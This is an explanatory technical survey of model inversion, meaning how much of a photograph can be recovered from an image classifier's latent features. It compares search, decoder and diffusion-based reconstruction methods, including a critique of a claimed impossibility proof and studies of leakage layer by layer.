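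Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimated intrinsic dimension with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They made many slightly noisy copies of an image and recorded the direction the model would move each one to make it more plausible. Near the surface, these directions point straight back at it. Together they span every direction that leaves the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the intrinsic dimension. The method gave 11 for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the method gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas Pope and colleagues had estimated between 7 and 13 for the whole dataset.

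If the ImageNet estimate is also about ten times too low, photographs vary in several hundred directions, still far fewer than 2,048. As photographs get larger, the number of directions also grows more slowly than the number of pixels, at least for some of the datasets in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which describes this evidence as limited.

A theorem by Hassler Whitney explains why the comparison matters. A smooth map from an m-dimensional surface into a space of at least 2m + 1 dimensions either keeps all points distinct or will do so after an arbitrarily small change. A curve drawn on paper may have to cross itself, but a wire in a room does not, because a slight nudge separates the strands wherever they touch. So 87 values are enough for a 43-dimensional surface, and 2,048 values are enough for any surface of up to 1,023 dimensions. A latent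 with 74 times fewer values than the photograph therefore need not be the same for two different photographs. The theorem does not establish this for any particular trained network, and it does not guarantee that the points stay far apart.

A latent with many values but few directions of variation can also hold the same information many times over. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the latents of 64 ImageNet photographs and then searched for images whose latents matched the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, even when noise had reduced the latent's correlation with the original to 0.3, the rebuilt image still had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the photograph. The top layers tolerated less noise.

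### Networks that discard nothing

Discarding information may still help a network to classify, as the information bottleneck principle suggests. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by building a network that cannot discard anything before its last step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b unchanged along with a + F(b), where F is a small ordinary network. If a is 5, b is 3 and F(3) is 10, the block outputs 3 and 15. To recover a, one computes F(3) again and subtracts it from 15. F can discard any amount of information, because recovering the input never requires inverting F.

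Ordinary networks also lose information when they shrink the grid. This one instead moves the pixels of each small square into separate channels, so the grid gets coarser while the number of values stays the same. In one version, every layer holds 150,528 values, as many as the input photograph.

That version had an error of 26.7% on ImageNet with 29 million weights, against 24.7% for a standard 50-layer ResNet with 26 million. A wider version matched the ResNet's error but needed 181 million weights. *m-RevNet* (2021), a later reversible design, reports consistently better accuracy than ResNets with the same number of weights, so reversible networks may not need extra weights to match ResNets. Running the 29-million-weight network backwards from its last grid reconstructed ImageNet photographs with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, little more than the computer's rounding error.

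As in other deep classifiers, each block still moved photographs of one class closer together and made the classes easier to separate. Information about the individual photograph became faint but did not disappear. Around a typical photograph, the 1,000 strongest directions accounted for 80% of the network's response to small changes, measured by the sum of squares, and the 10,000 strongest for 97%. The other 140,000 or so accounted for the last 3%. The exact subtraction recovers these weak directions, but a little noise in the latent would swamp them. In ordinary networks, the number of directions that the encoder transmits strongly limits reconstruction.

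The result shows that a network can classify ImageNet images well without losing information, but not that ResNet-50 keeps everything. As *PIE* (2021) points out, the reversible network does not compress the data and is invertible only up to its last layer. After that it averages each grid, as ResNet-50 does, and is no longer guaranteed to be invertible.

### The argument that nobody can invert a smaller latent

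Samuelson (2026) argues in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* that recovering an encoder's input is logically impossible if the output is shorter than the input. Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, proposes a system that keeps the encoder with the private data and releases only the latents.

The proof starts from an encoder f that turns D numbers into a latent of E numbers, where E is smaller than D. The encoder is a neural network, so it is continuous, which means that small changes in the input make small changes in the output. Samuelson assumes that the inputs fill an open region of D-dimensional space, so around some input, every small enough change in any direction gives another possible input. Suppose that f never sends two inputs to the same latent, and add zeros to each latent until it has D numbers. A theorem called invariance of domain implies that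 these lengthened latents also fill an open region. But they all end in zero, so changing the last number of any of them, however slightly, gives a point outside the region. This is a contradiction, so at least two inputs must share a latent, and no function can recover both from it.

The next step uses information theory. If two possible inputs share a latent, then the conditional entropy H(X|Z) is above zero. Fano's inequality states that

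H(X|Z) ≤ H(P) + P log₂(M − 1)

where P is the probability that the attacker's best guess is wrong, H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, and M is the number of possible inputs. The left side is positive, so P must be positive as well, however much computing power the attacker has. Samuelson then estimates the attacker's chance of success as 1 divided by the number of inputs that could have produced the latent. With 32-bit values this is put at 1/2³²ᴰ, which is practically zero.

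In this account, an attacker who does not know the encoder is even worse off. They have to consider inputs of every possible length, so their uncertainty is infinite and their probability of recovering the input is exactly zero.

### Recovering the exact input and recovering a close one

The proof that some inputs must share a latent assumes, as Samuelson states, that the data has "genuine D-dimensional variability". The proof is correct under this assumption, but the assumption contradicts the manifold hypothesis. If photographs vary in only a few hundred directions, they fill no open region, and a latent of 2,048 values can in principle keep them all distinct. The proof also doesn't apply to the first four stages of ResNet-50, whose latents have more values than the photograph.

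The information-theoretic step also has a gap. It treats inputs as a finite set because computers store numbers with limited precision, but it relies on a theorem about open regions, which a finite set doesn't contain. For example, a single number was enough to tell the phone's eight pictures apart.

Samuelson's conclusion about exact recovery still holds for the pooled latent, but for a simpler reason. The pooled latent has 65,536 bits, or 0.44 bits for each colour value in the photograph, while lossless image formats such as PNG typically need several bits per value. It therefore cannot determine every pixel of every photograph. Much of what it has to leave out is sensor noise, which varies freely from pixel to pixel and which viewers would not miss.

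Fano's inequality concerns exact recovery, which is a strange standard for a photograph. A guess is wrong if a single colour value is off by one level out of 255. A reconstruction with every value off by one level would count as a failure, yet its PSNR would be 48 decibels and a person could not tell it from the original. The guarantee is weak even for exact recovery. If one bit of uncertainty remains about a photograph with 1,204,224 bits of raw data, the inequality allows an attacker to be wrong as rarely as once in about 1.2 million attempts.

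An encoder that replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their average halves the number of values and has no inverse, since 100 and 102 give the same average as 0 and 202. An attacker who sees 101 and guesses 101 for both values is wrong in either case, but the error is invisible for 100 and 102. Pairs like that are far more common in photographs, because neighbouring values are usually similar.

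What matters for privacy is how far apart the preimages are, and not how many there are. If the attacker wants the lowest mean squared error, the best answer is the average of the preimages, weighted by how likely each one is, and the expected error is their variance. Samuelson's proof establishes that the variance is above zero. It gives no information about its size. The estimate of 1/2³²ᴰ goes wrong in the same way, since it counts every possible input, including those with a different latent, and treats static as being as likely as a face. (Exactness is a more sensible standard for text, where an attacker can often recover every word.)

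Samuelson's argument that the uncertainty is infinite contains a mathematical error. Samuelson assumes that the uncertainty grows at least in proportion to the input's length d, and concludes that the probability-weighted total is infinite even if long inputs become exponentially unlikely. But if the uncertainty is proportional to d and the probability halves with each extra dimension, the total is proportional to Σ d/2ᵈ, which is 2. In practice, an attacker usually knows that a photo service receives photographs, and often knows the encoder.

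Samuelson also tested the system on eight datasets, each time training a decoder on matched pairs of latents and inputs and comparing it with a baseline that ignored the latent and always gave the typical input. The decoder never beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. The latents were extremely short, with two values for the three image datasets and at most 64 for the others. Handwritten digits vary in more than two directions by even the lowest estimate, so the proof's conclusion is plausible there.

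But the decoder also missed information that the latents contained. A simple classifier identified the digit from the two MNIST values with 98.61% accuracy. Given the latent of a 7, a decoder could therefore usually output the average 7, which tends to be closer to the true picture than the average of all digits. Yet this decoder did no better than the overall average. On the pictures of clothing and the mammograms, it did far worse than the baseline, which it could have matched by ignoring the latent. These failures suggest that the decoder was badly trained, so the experiment is weak evidence that a better one would fail.

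Samuelson then tried to infer single attributes. The attack beat the baseline by 35 percentage points at guessing whether an MNIST digit was odd, and by 40 points at recognising upper-body garments in the clothing pictures. Both attributes follow directly from the label, which these latents are meant to keep. On two sets of credit records, whose attributes were not built from the label in this way, the attack did no better than the baseline. This is more encouraging for latents of two values, but it can't be extended to ResNet-50's 2,048 values without running the attack there.

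## How is an input reconstructed from its latent?

An attacker who holds a latent z wants a picture that the encoder f turns into z and that could plausibly be a real photograph. Bayes' rule combines these two conditions. An encoder such as ResNet-50 always gives the same latent for the same picture, so

p(x|z) = p(x) / p(z) if f(x) = z, and 0 otherwise,

where p(x) is the prior probability of the picture x and p(z) is the total prior probability of all the preimages of z. This distribution contains everything that the latent and the prior can tell the attacker. Nobody can compute it for photographs, because that would mean running every possible picture through the encoder.

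Researchers have found three ways to reconstruct an input from its latent. The first is to search for a picture whose latent matches. The second is to train a decoder on squared error. The decoder then outputs roughly the average of the distribution of pictures that could have produced the latent. The third is to use a generative model, which has learned what photographs look like, to sample a single plausible picture from that distribution.

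### Searching for a picture that matches

The search method for deep classifiers goes back to Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, who wanted to find out what these networks retain, not to attack anyone. They looked for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − z‖² / ‖z‖² + λR(x).

The first term is small when the candidate's latent is close to z. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the picture looks less natural, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and runs for hundreds of steps. At each step, the attacker runs the candidate through the encoder, measures the mismatch, works backwards through the layers to find how each pixel should change to reduce it, and then changes all the pixels slightly. Working backwards requires the encoder's weights, so the attacker needs white-box access.

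Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties. One keeps colour values within their normal range. The other, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures. With the previous section's encoder, which averages neighbouring pairs, this penalty selects two equal values, the smoothest pair with the right average. Where the latent doesn't determine the pixels, the reconstruction relies on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are alike.

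The method worked on AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier from 2012, but it did not give a unique answer. Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained five different reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores of one photograph. Some reconstructions of a flamingo showed several copies of the bird at different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the remaining mismatch between the reconstruction's latent and the original's as a share of the typical distance between the latents of two photographs. For the class scores, it was 8.5% with a strong penalty and 5.3% with a penalty a hundred times weaker. With a much weaker penalty, however, the pictures barely resembled anything natural, so a closer match to the latent does not imply a closer match to the photograph.

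Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, measured this gap with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Shu ran the search on 16 photographs, from three random starting points each, for 2,000 steps. The latents of the resulting pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target latents, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The pictures had a similarity of only 0.035 with the original photographs, and pictures from different starting points had a similarity of 0.101 with each other. Shu's own method scored 0.939 against the originals, but it uses the original photograph to set up its calculations, so it can help interpret a network but is no use to an attacker.

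### Training a decoder

Instead of searching anew for each latent, an attacker can train a second network, a decoder g, to turn latents into pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, ran the ImageNet training photographs through an encoder and chose the weights of g to minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(zᵢ)‖²

over the resulting pairs of photographs xᵢ and latents zᵢ. This needs only the encoder's outputs, so a black-box attacker can do it too. It also changes what counts as an error, since the search compares latents and the decoder's training compares pictures.

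The decoder learns a prior from its training photographs, so it needs no separate penalty for unnatural pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to reconstruct colour photographs from HOG, an older, hand-designed description of an image's edges, which they computed from greyscale copies. The descriptions contained no colour information, but the decoder often used its prior to colour sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. It left areas grey where it could not predict a colour, as with some pictures of people, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. An attacker looking at a reconstruction cannot tell which colours came from the latent and which from the prior.

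The decoder's average error on these descriptions was 0.24 of the typical distance between two photographs, compared with 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. On the later layers of AlexNet, the search gave sharper pictures but lost the colours and positions of objects, which the decoder kept in blurred form.

### Why squared error produces blur

The blur follows from the training objective. Take one latent z, and let m be the average of its preimages, each weighted by its probability p(x|z). If the decoder outputs the picture g, its error on a photograph x is x − g = (x − m) + (m − g). Squaring this and averaging over the preimages gives

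E[‖x − g‖² | z] = E[‖x − m‖² | z] + ‖m − g‖².

The cross term, 2(m − g)·E[x − m | z], is zero because m is the average of the preimages. The first term on the right is the variance of the preimages, which no decoder can change. The second term is zero only when g equals m. Training on squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards this average, which a real decoder approximates as far as its size and training data allow. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for the blurred output of variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild pictures.

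Suppose that, given the latent, a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A decoder that outputs grey (0.5) is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. A method that picks black or white at random is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5. The grey output therefore scores better, with a PSNR of about 6 decibels against 3, even though the true pixel is never grey.

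The same thing happens to whole textures. Suppose a latent records a fence of black and white slats but not their exact position. Averaging over all possible positions gives a plain grey panel, while choosing one at random gives a crisp fence whose slats are probably in the wrong place. A person would recognise the crisp picture as a fence and might not recognise the panel, but the panel has the higher PSNR.

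Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the factor of two is general. A picture drawn at random from p(x|z) has exactly twice the mean squared error of the average, m. Given z, the true photograph and the random draw are independent and have the same variance around m, so their difference has twice that variance. Realistic detail therefore never has to lower PSNR by more than about 3 decibels.

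Choosing the most probable preimage does not solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli added noise to grids of handwritten digits in which about one square in eleven was blank. The blanks were all identical, whereas each digit image made up only one in 59,400 of the set. As the noise increased, a blank became the most probable answer for more of the squares.

Blau and Michaeli measure realism by how well the best possible judge could tell a method's pictures from real photographs. They prove that, beyond a certain limit, no method can reduce its average error without making its pictures easier to tell from real photographs. This holds for every measure of error, including those such as LPIPS that compare pictures by their features in another network. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) derives a related result for squared error, in which more realistic output brings more uncertainty and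 therefore a larger error.

Realism alone is not evidence that a reconstruction is accurate. A method that ignored the latent and returned a random real photograph would pass any test of realism. A blurred reconstruction is easier to interpret in this respect, because its sharp details are the ones the preimages share.

### Drawing on a generative model

A generative model turns random numbers into pictures, and the good ones have learned from millions of photographs what a plausible picture looks like. This is a much richer prior than the assumption that neighbouring pixels are alike. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used a diffusion model similar to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Let D(v) be the picture that the generator makes from the starting numbers v. The attack finds the v that minimises

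‖f(D(v)) − z‖² + λ TV(D(v)),

where TV is total variation. This is still a search for a matching latent, but it moves through the generator's inputs instead of through pixels, so every candidate is a picture that the generator can produce. For a black-box attacker, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict v directly from the latent, using pairs of photographs and latents as a decoder does.

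They averaged their results over 100 photographs at three depths of ResNet-50. At the deepest, layer 36, searching over pixels gave a PSNR of 8.04 decibels. Searching through only the last part of the generator, the decoder that turns its internal numbers into pixels, gave 18.3, and searching through the whole generator gave 29.9. The PSNR formula printed in the paper is not the standard one, so these figures are better compared with each other than with those of other studies.

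The attacker can also give the generator a text hint. For photographs with plain backgrounds, Zhang and colleagues supplied "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" or "snow" and raised the PSNR at layer 48 from 5.2 to 14.9 decibels. These hints were all correct, and a correct background can raise the PSNR a lot even if the object in front of it is wrong. A more specific hint about a yellow pickup truck made another reconstruction worse, because the generator drew a vehicle of the wrong shape in the wrong place.

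If a camera sends latents continuously, an attacker can also use the similarity between nearby frames. Zhang and colleagues jointly reconstructed four video frames taken half a second apart, penalising differences between their starting numbers. This improved the reconstructions by 7.3 decibels on average.

### FIA-Flow

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) combines a decoder with a generative model in an attack called FIA-Flow. The attack needs black-box access and only 4,096 photographs, about 0.32% of the ImageNet training set.

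Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures, and it comes with an autoencoder that turns a picture into a small grid of numbers and back again. The word "code" will stand for that grid here, to keep it apart from the classifier's latent. FIA-Flow reconstructs a photograph in three steps:

1. An alignment network turns the latent into a rough code c₀. Ren and colleagues train it to make c₀ close to c₁, the code of the true photograph, and to make the decoded picture close to the photograph itself.
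2. A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion, corrects the rough code. In training it sees points on the straight line between the two codes, cₜ = (1 − t)c₀ + tc₁ with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction c₁ − c₀. This technique is called flow matching. In an attack, the corrected code is c₀ + v(c₀, 0), where v is the network's prediction at the start of the line.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the corrected code into a picture.

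The averaging result also applies to the second step. The latent determines c₀, so if the network were trained on squared error alone, a single step would move c₀ to the average code of the preimages, and the result would be blurred. Ren and colleagues add a loss on the finished picture that includes LPIPS, which penalises missing texture. This loss probably accounts for much of the sharpness.

They tested the attack on 1,000 other ImageNet photographs. The early cut in the table is at the end of ResNet-50's second stage, and the late cut is at the end of the fifth. FIA-Align is the alignment network followed by the autoencoder's decoder, without the correction.

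| Cut | Method | PSNR | LPIPS | Correct label from ResNet-50 | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 13.83 | 0.593 | 13.4% | 17.5% |
| Early | FIA-Align | 29.86 | 0.157 | 64.3% | 70.0% |
| Early | FIA-Flow | 30.01 | 0.100 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Late | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 13.55 | 0.851 | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Late | FIA-Align | 20.36 | 0.643 | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Late | FIA-Flow | 20.31 | 0.397 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

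ResNet-50 correctly classified 71.3% of FIA-Flow's reconstructions from the early cut, close to the roughly 75% that a standard ResNet-50 achieves on original photographs, but only 36.8% of those from the late cut. FIA-Align's late-cut reconstructions had a slightly higher PSNR but were blurred, and ResNet-50 correctly classified only 4.4% of them.

The recognition figures should be read with caution because ResNet-50 is also the network under attack, and it can label a reconstruction correctly even when a person can't see the object in it. Ren and colleagues therefore used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, to describe each original and its reconstruction and judge whether the two descriptions had the same main object. At the late cut, they did for only 18.0% of FIA-Flow's reconstructions. The gap was also wide for Deep Image Prior, a search method, which scored 27.3%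 by ResNet-50's labels and 9.4% by gpt-4o-mini's judgment.

The 18.0% comes from correcting the code in a single step. When Ren and colleagues used five smaller steps, the language model found the same object in 37.3% of the pictures, while the PSNR fell from 20.31 to 19.61 decibels. Measured by object matches, the single-step default therefore understates how much the late latent reveals.

The attack also worked on photographs unlike those used for training. Ren and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and applied it to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each. They ran an object detector on the originals and the reconstructions, and the results agreed 69% by a looser criterion and 59% by a stricter one.

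### Predicting what the latent leaves open

FIA-Flow returns one picture for each latent, although many pictures may share that latent. Perera and colleagues instead estimate how those pictures vary and sample one at random. Their method also works on Stable Diffusion's codes and needs only black-box access.

One network first predicts μ, the average code of the preimages, by minimising squared error. A second network uses the remaining errors to predict how far, and in which directions, the preimages' codes spread around that average. The spread differs between pictures and between parts of a picture. For example, a latent might almost completely determine how a plain wall looks but leave a tree's leaves uncertain.

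The direction of the spread matters because neighbouring values vary together. Suppose that two adjacent pixels are either both black or both white, with equal chance. If a method picks each one separately, it produces one black and one white pixel half the time, which never occurs in the real photographs. Perera and colleagues describe the spread with a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of values varies together. A full matrix would be far too large to predict, so they write it as AAᵀ, where A links only positions within a window of 5 by 5. The method then draws random numbers ε and starts from the code

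c₀ = μ + Aε.

Flow matching moves this code to the code of a realistic picture in 20 evaluations of a network adapted from Stable Diffusion. The network receives the latent as an input at every step. Without the latent, training would only ensure that the starting codes of all photographs, taken together, end up as the codes of realistic pictures, so the starting code for one photograph could turn into a picture with a quite different latent.

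Each draw of ε gives a different picture for the same latent, so an attacker could run the method several times and distrust the details that change between pictures.

### The comparison on five networks

Perera and colleagues tested the method on the image classifiers ConvNeXt and Swin, on DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels, and on SigLIP 2 and PE, which were trained to match images with text. They retrained the rival methods under the same conditions, making a change that improved FIA-Flow. The table compares their method with FIA-Flow at five steps, the setting that gave FIA-Flow its lowest LPIPS. The last two columns give the share of reconstructions to which CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, assigned the same label as the original.

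| Network | PSNR, FIA-Flow | PSNR, Perera et al. | LPIPS, FIA-Flow | LPIPS, Perera et al. | Same label, FIA-Flow | Same label, Perera et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 21.20 | 20.78 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| Swin | 21.72 | 21.27 | 0.168 | 0.159 | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| DINOv3 | 20.85 | 20.57 | 0.207 | 0.193 | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 20.46 | 20.20 | 0.199 | 0.197 | 78.2% | 79.3% |
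| PE | 22.08 | 21.81 | 0.163 | 0.154 | 80.7% | 81.2% |

Their method had lower PSNR and better LPIPS on every network, as expected from the tradeoff. The LPIPS advantage was 1% to 8%, which is small compared with the difference between either method and a plain decoder. On ConvNeXt, the two simplest decoders had an LPIPS of about 0.65. The comparison omits the strongest method in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, which searches for or predicts the inputs of a whole diffusion model.

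FeatInv, another attack based on a diffusion model, shows that realistic reconstructions can be misleading. It starts from noise unrelated to the latent. On all five networks it scored highest on MUSIQ, a measure of image quality that is calculated without the original. But its LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the original, was about twice that of Perera and colleagues' method, and its PSNR on ConvNeXt was only 15.17 decibels.

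Perera and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time on ConvNeXt. Starting from the average code without randomness gave a higher PSNR than the full method (21.24 against 20.78) but a much worse LPIPS (0.262 against 0.171). Adding random noise of one fixed strength lowered the LPIPS to 0.175, so predicting the spread improved it by only another 0.004. Predicting the spread had a somewhat larger effect on how well another model could outline the objects in the picture, raising that score from 63.2% to 65.9%. Withholding the latent from the flow network worsened the LPIPS to 0.212. Most of the gain therefore came from starting with some randomness and giving the network the latent throughout.

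The same trained network can also produce the blurred average. In theory, a single large step from c₀ leads to the average code of the preimages, and in the experiment this gave a PSNR of 21.87 and an LPIPS of 0.421. Using twenty evaluations produced sharp pictures, with a PSNR of 20.78 and an LPIPS of 0.171. Their PSNR was 1.1 decibels lower than the average's, whereas a perfect random draw would be 3 decibels below a perfect average. Either the average was imperfect, or the sharp pictures varied less than the true preimages do.

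The method assumes that the latent keeps the layout of the photograph, so it cannot be applied to ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled values. FIA-Flow's late cut also comes before pooling, so neither set of results shows what an attacker could recover from the pooled latent.

### Inversion as a service

Perera and colleagues argue that inversion can be an attack, but can also be useful to the people who run a split-inference system. If a camera's detector raises an alert, a person who has only the latent could reconstruct the picture to see what caused it. If a server has to perform a task the encoder wasn't designed for, it could reconstruct the picture and run an existing vision model on it, without any change to the device. CLIP's labels for reconstructions and originals agreed about 80% of the time, which is evidence that this can work.

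The second example is also a privacy threat, because a server that can run any vision model on the reconstructed pictures can extract information that the camera's owner never agreed to share.

The first example depends on how the viewer treats the generated detail. A reconstruction may be good enough to show whether a person or a dog set off the alarm. But if the latent does not determine a face, the generator will still draw one, and a viewer who relies on it could identify the wrong person. The method estimates a map of which parts of a picture are uncertain, but Perera and colleagues pass this map to the flow network and do not test whether it helps a viewer. If the owner wants someone to check an alert, it is often simplest for the device to send that one photograph.

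## Which layers and networks reveal the most?

Reconstructions get worse when the latent comes from a deeper layer, but not at a steady rate. In one 152-layer classifier, the error stayed low through most of the network and then roughly tripled within a few blocks. In a small vision transformer, an attacker could still reconstruct the image from the last block. The number of values in the latent explains only part of these differences. The task the network learned and which of those values its classifier uses also matter.

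### AlexNet, one decoder per layer

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The network has five convolutional layers, CONV1 to CONV5, which keep the photograph's spatial layout, and three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, which do not. CONV5 outputs 9,216 values, FC6 and FC7 output 4,096 each, and FC8 outputs the 1,000 class scores.

Images rebuilt from the convolutional layers looked much like the originals, losing only fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled from CONV5 to FC6, where the spatial grid disappears. Even from the 1,000 class scores, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough position of large objects. An app that shares all its scores therefore reveals more about the image than the label alone would.

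Most of this information is in the low scores. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded only the five highest scores, they lost most of the picture. When they removed those five and decoded the other 995, they kept most of it. The low scores record how much the photograph resembles classes it does not belong to.

Replacing every non-zero value at FC6 with the same constant left the reconstruction almost unchanged, so the decoder relied almost entirely on which values were zero. That pattern takes up at most 4,096 bits. Rounding a latent, even to one bit per value, may therefore protect the picture less than one would expect.

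### How much the classification task costs

A layer can lose information because it is narrow or because training didn't require the network to preserve the picture. To separate these causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same layers, adjusting AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's to reconstruct the input. The latents stayed the same size, but the errors at the higher layers were much lower. Reconstructions from CONV5 were almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were blurred, though far less than with the original weights. The 4,096 values of FC6 can therefore hold much more information about a photograph than they do in a classifier.

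The autoencoders also gave a strange result nearer the input, where the error was quite high at CONV1 and lowest at CONV4. Within a single network, the data processing inequality implies that CONV4 cannot hold more information about the input than CONV1. But each autoencoder had its own weights, and Dosovitskiy and Brox think the deeper ones learned a better prior. The error measured at a layer therefore depends on the decoder as well as the latent.

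Spiridonov and colleagues made a related comparison on individual layers, measuring how much of a layer's input a decoder could recover from its output. The decoder recovered slightly less from trained filters than from random ones in 10 of 13 networks. The average difference ranged from 10 percentage points less in AlexNet to 4 points more in a ResNet-18. Filters trained for reconstruction preserved more than both in nearly every layer. Classification training therefore removes little that random filters would have kept, but mostly fails to add the preservation that training for reconstruction would bring.

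Recovery fell from nearly 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last in seven of the nine ImageNet networks tested. The other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, ended at 66% and 79%. In ResNet-50, depth predicted recovery poorly, because layers that increase the number of channels preserve nearly everything at any depth, while layers that reduce it lose a lot. The best predictor was the number of independent directions in which a layer's input varies, divided by the number of output channels.

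A late layer can pass on most of its input even if the photograph can't be recovered there. The last layer of a VGG16 trained on ten classes passed on 98% of its input, compared with 75% for one trained on a hundred classes. The gap was the same when that layer had random filters, so it came from the layer's input. When a network has only ten classes to separate, fewer independent directions probably reach its last layers, so those layers have less to lose.

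### Leakage and guessing

A reconstruction combines details that the latent contains, called leakage, with details that the decoder fills in from its prior. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded green grass from colourless edge descriptors, the green came from the prior. The colour gives an attacker no information about the particular lawn, because the decoder would colour almost any lawn green.

A correctly guessed detail produces the same pixels as a leaked one, so researchers cannot tell them apart by comparing the reconstruction with the original. They have to change something and check whether the reconstruction changes accordingly.

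The most direct test changes one property of the input. Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple and shifted its hue to make a green apple and a blue one. Their decoder recovered the right colour from the class scores each time. A decoder that relied only on the apple's shape would have given all three the same colour, so the scores do contain colour information.

The same test gave the opposite result for brightness in the edge descriptors. These are normalised to remove absolute brightness, yet the decoder rendered dark regions dark and bright regions bright. When Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder was inferring a plausible brightness from the edges. This negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because another decoder might recover a trace of brightness that this one did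 not use.

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for two image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They then looked for a single matrix that turns the latent of any photograph into the latent of the same photograph with red and blue swapped. When they applied this matrix at every position and decoded the result, the pictures came out with the two colours swapped. Because the same matrix works for different photographs, this is good evidence that the latent stores colour in a consistent form and that the decoder gets colour from it.

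The attacker's training images can also affect the reconstruction. In *Golden Partition Zone*, Liu and Zhu (2025) attacked a network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters, using three decoders trained separately on Japanese characters, digits and Latin letters. All three recovered the right characters from the earlier layers. From deep layers, the decoder trained on digits produced shapes like a 0, and the one trained on letters produced shapes like a D. The parts of a reconstruction that change with the attacker's training data are therefore guesses based on that data.

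Finally, an experimenter can break the link between latent and picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox fed random values to their decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers and still got somewhat realistic images. Spiridonov and colleagues trained decoders on shuffled pairs of latents and pictures, and the larger decoders scored 11% to 12% on average. A recovery of about 10% from decoders of that size is therefore not evidence of leakage.

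### Estimating the range of possible inputs

A decoder trained on squared error returns one blurred picture. The blur shows that something is uncertain, but not what the alternatives are. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2019) trains models that assign a probability to every possible picture, given the latent. They generate a picture one pixel at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, and each pixel depends on the latent and the pixels before it.

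These probabilities also give a lower bound on the information in the latent. If q(x|z) is the model's probability for the true picture x, then

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − E[−log₂ q(x|z)].

The last term is the average number of bits the model needs to store the picture for someone who already has the latent. No model can need fewer than H(X|Z) bits on average, so a better model gives a bound closer to the true value. Suppose the latent keeps the animal and the setting, which narrows the phone's eight pictures to two. A perfect model gives each of the two a probability of one half and needs 1 bit, so the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the true value. A model that didn't use the latent would need 3 bits, and the bound would be zero. Nobody knows H(X) for photographs, so Nash and colleagues reported only how the bound changes from layer to layer.

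One study inverted small classifiers for MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 256 values and a layer of class scores. Samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the inputs. Samples from the second kept the position, style and colours of objects but varied in fine detail. Samples from the fully connected layer varied much more, especially on CIFAR-10, but still kept colours and the general structure of the scene. For the digits, even the class scores revealed the style and slant of the handwriting.

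The bound fell most between the two convolutional layers, even though the pictures still looked alike there. The samples diverged most visibly at the fully connected layer. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail takes up. A layer can lose most of its bits while everything recognisable remains, so someone worried about privacy should not rank layers by bits alone. Part of the drop may also come from the models, since the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound.

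To check the samples, Nash and colleagues ran them back through the classifier and measured how far their latents were from the target latent. At the second layer on CIFAR-10, the samples were closer to the target on average (0.064) than the nearest training image was (0.096). At the fully connected layer, they were further away (0.739 against 0.528). Many of the samples for the fully connected layer were therefore not close to being preimages, and their variety overstates how much inputs with the same latent can differ.

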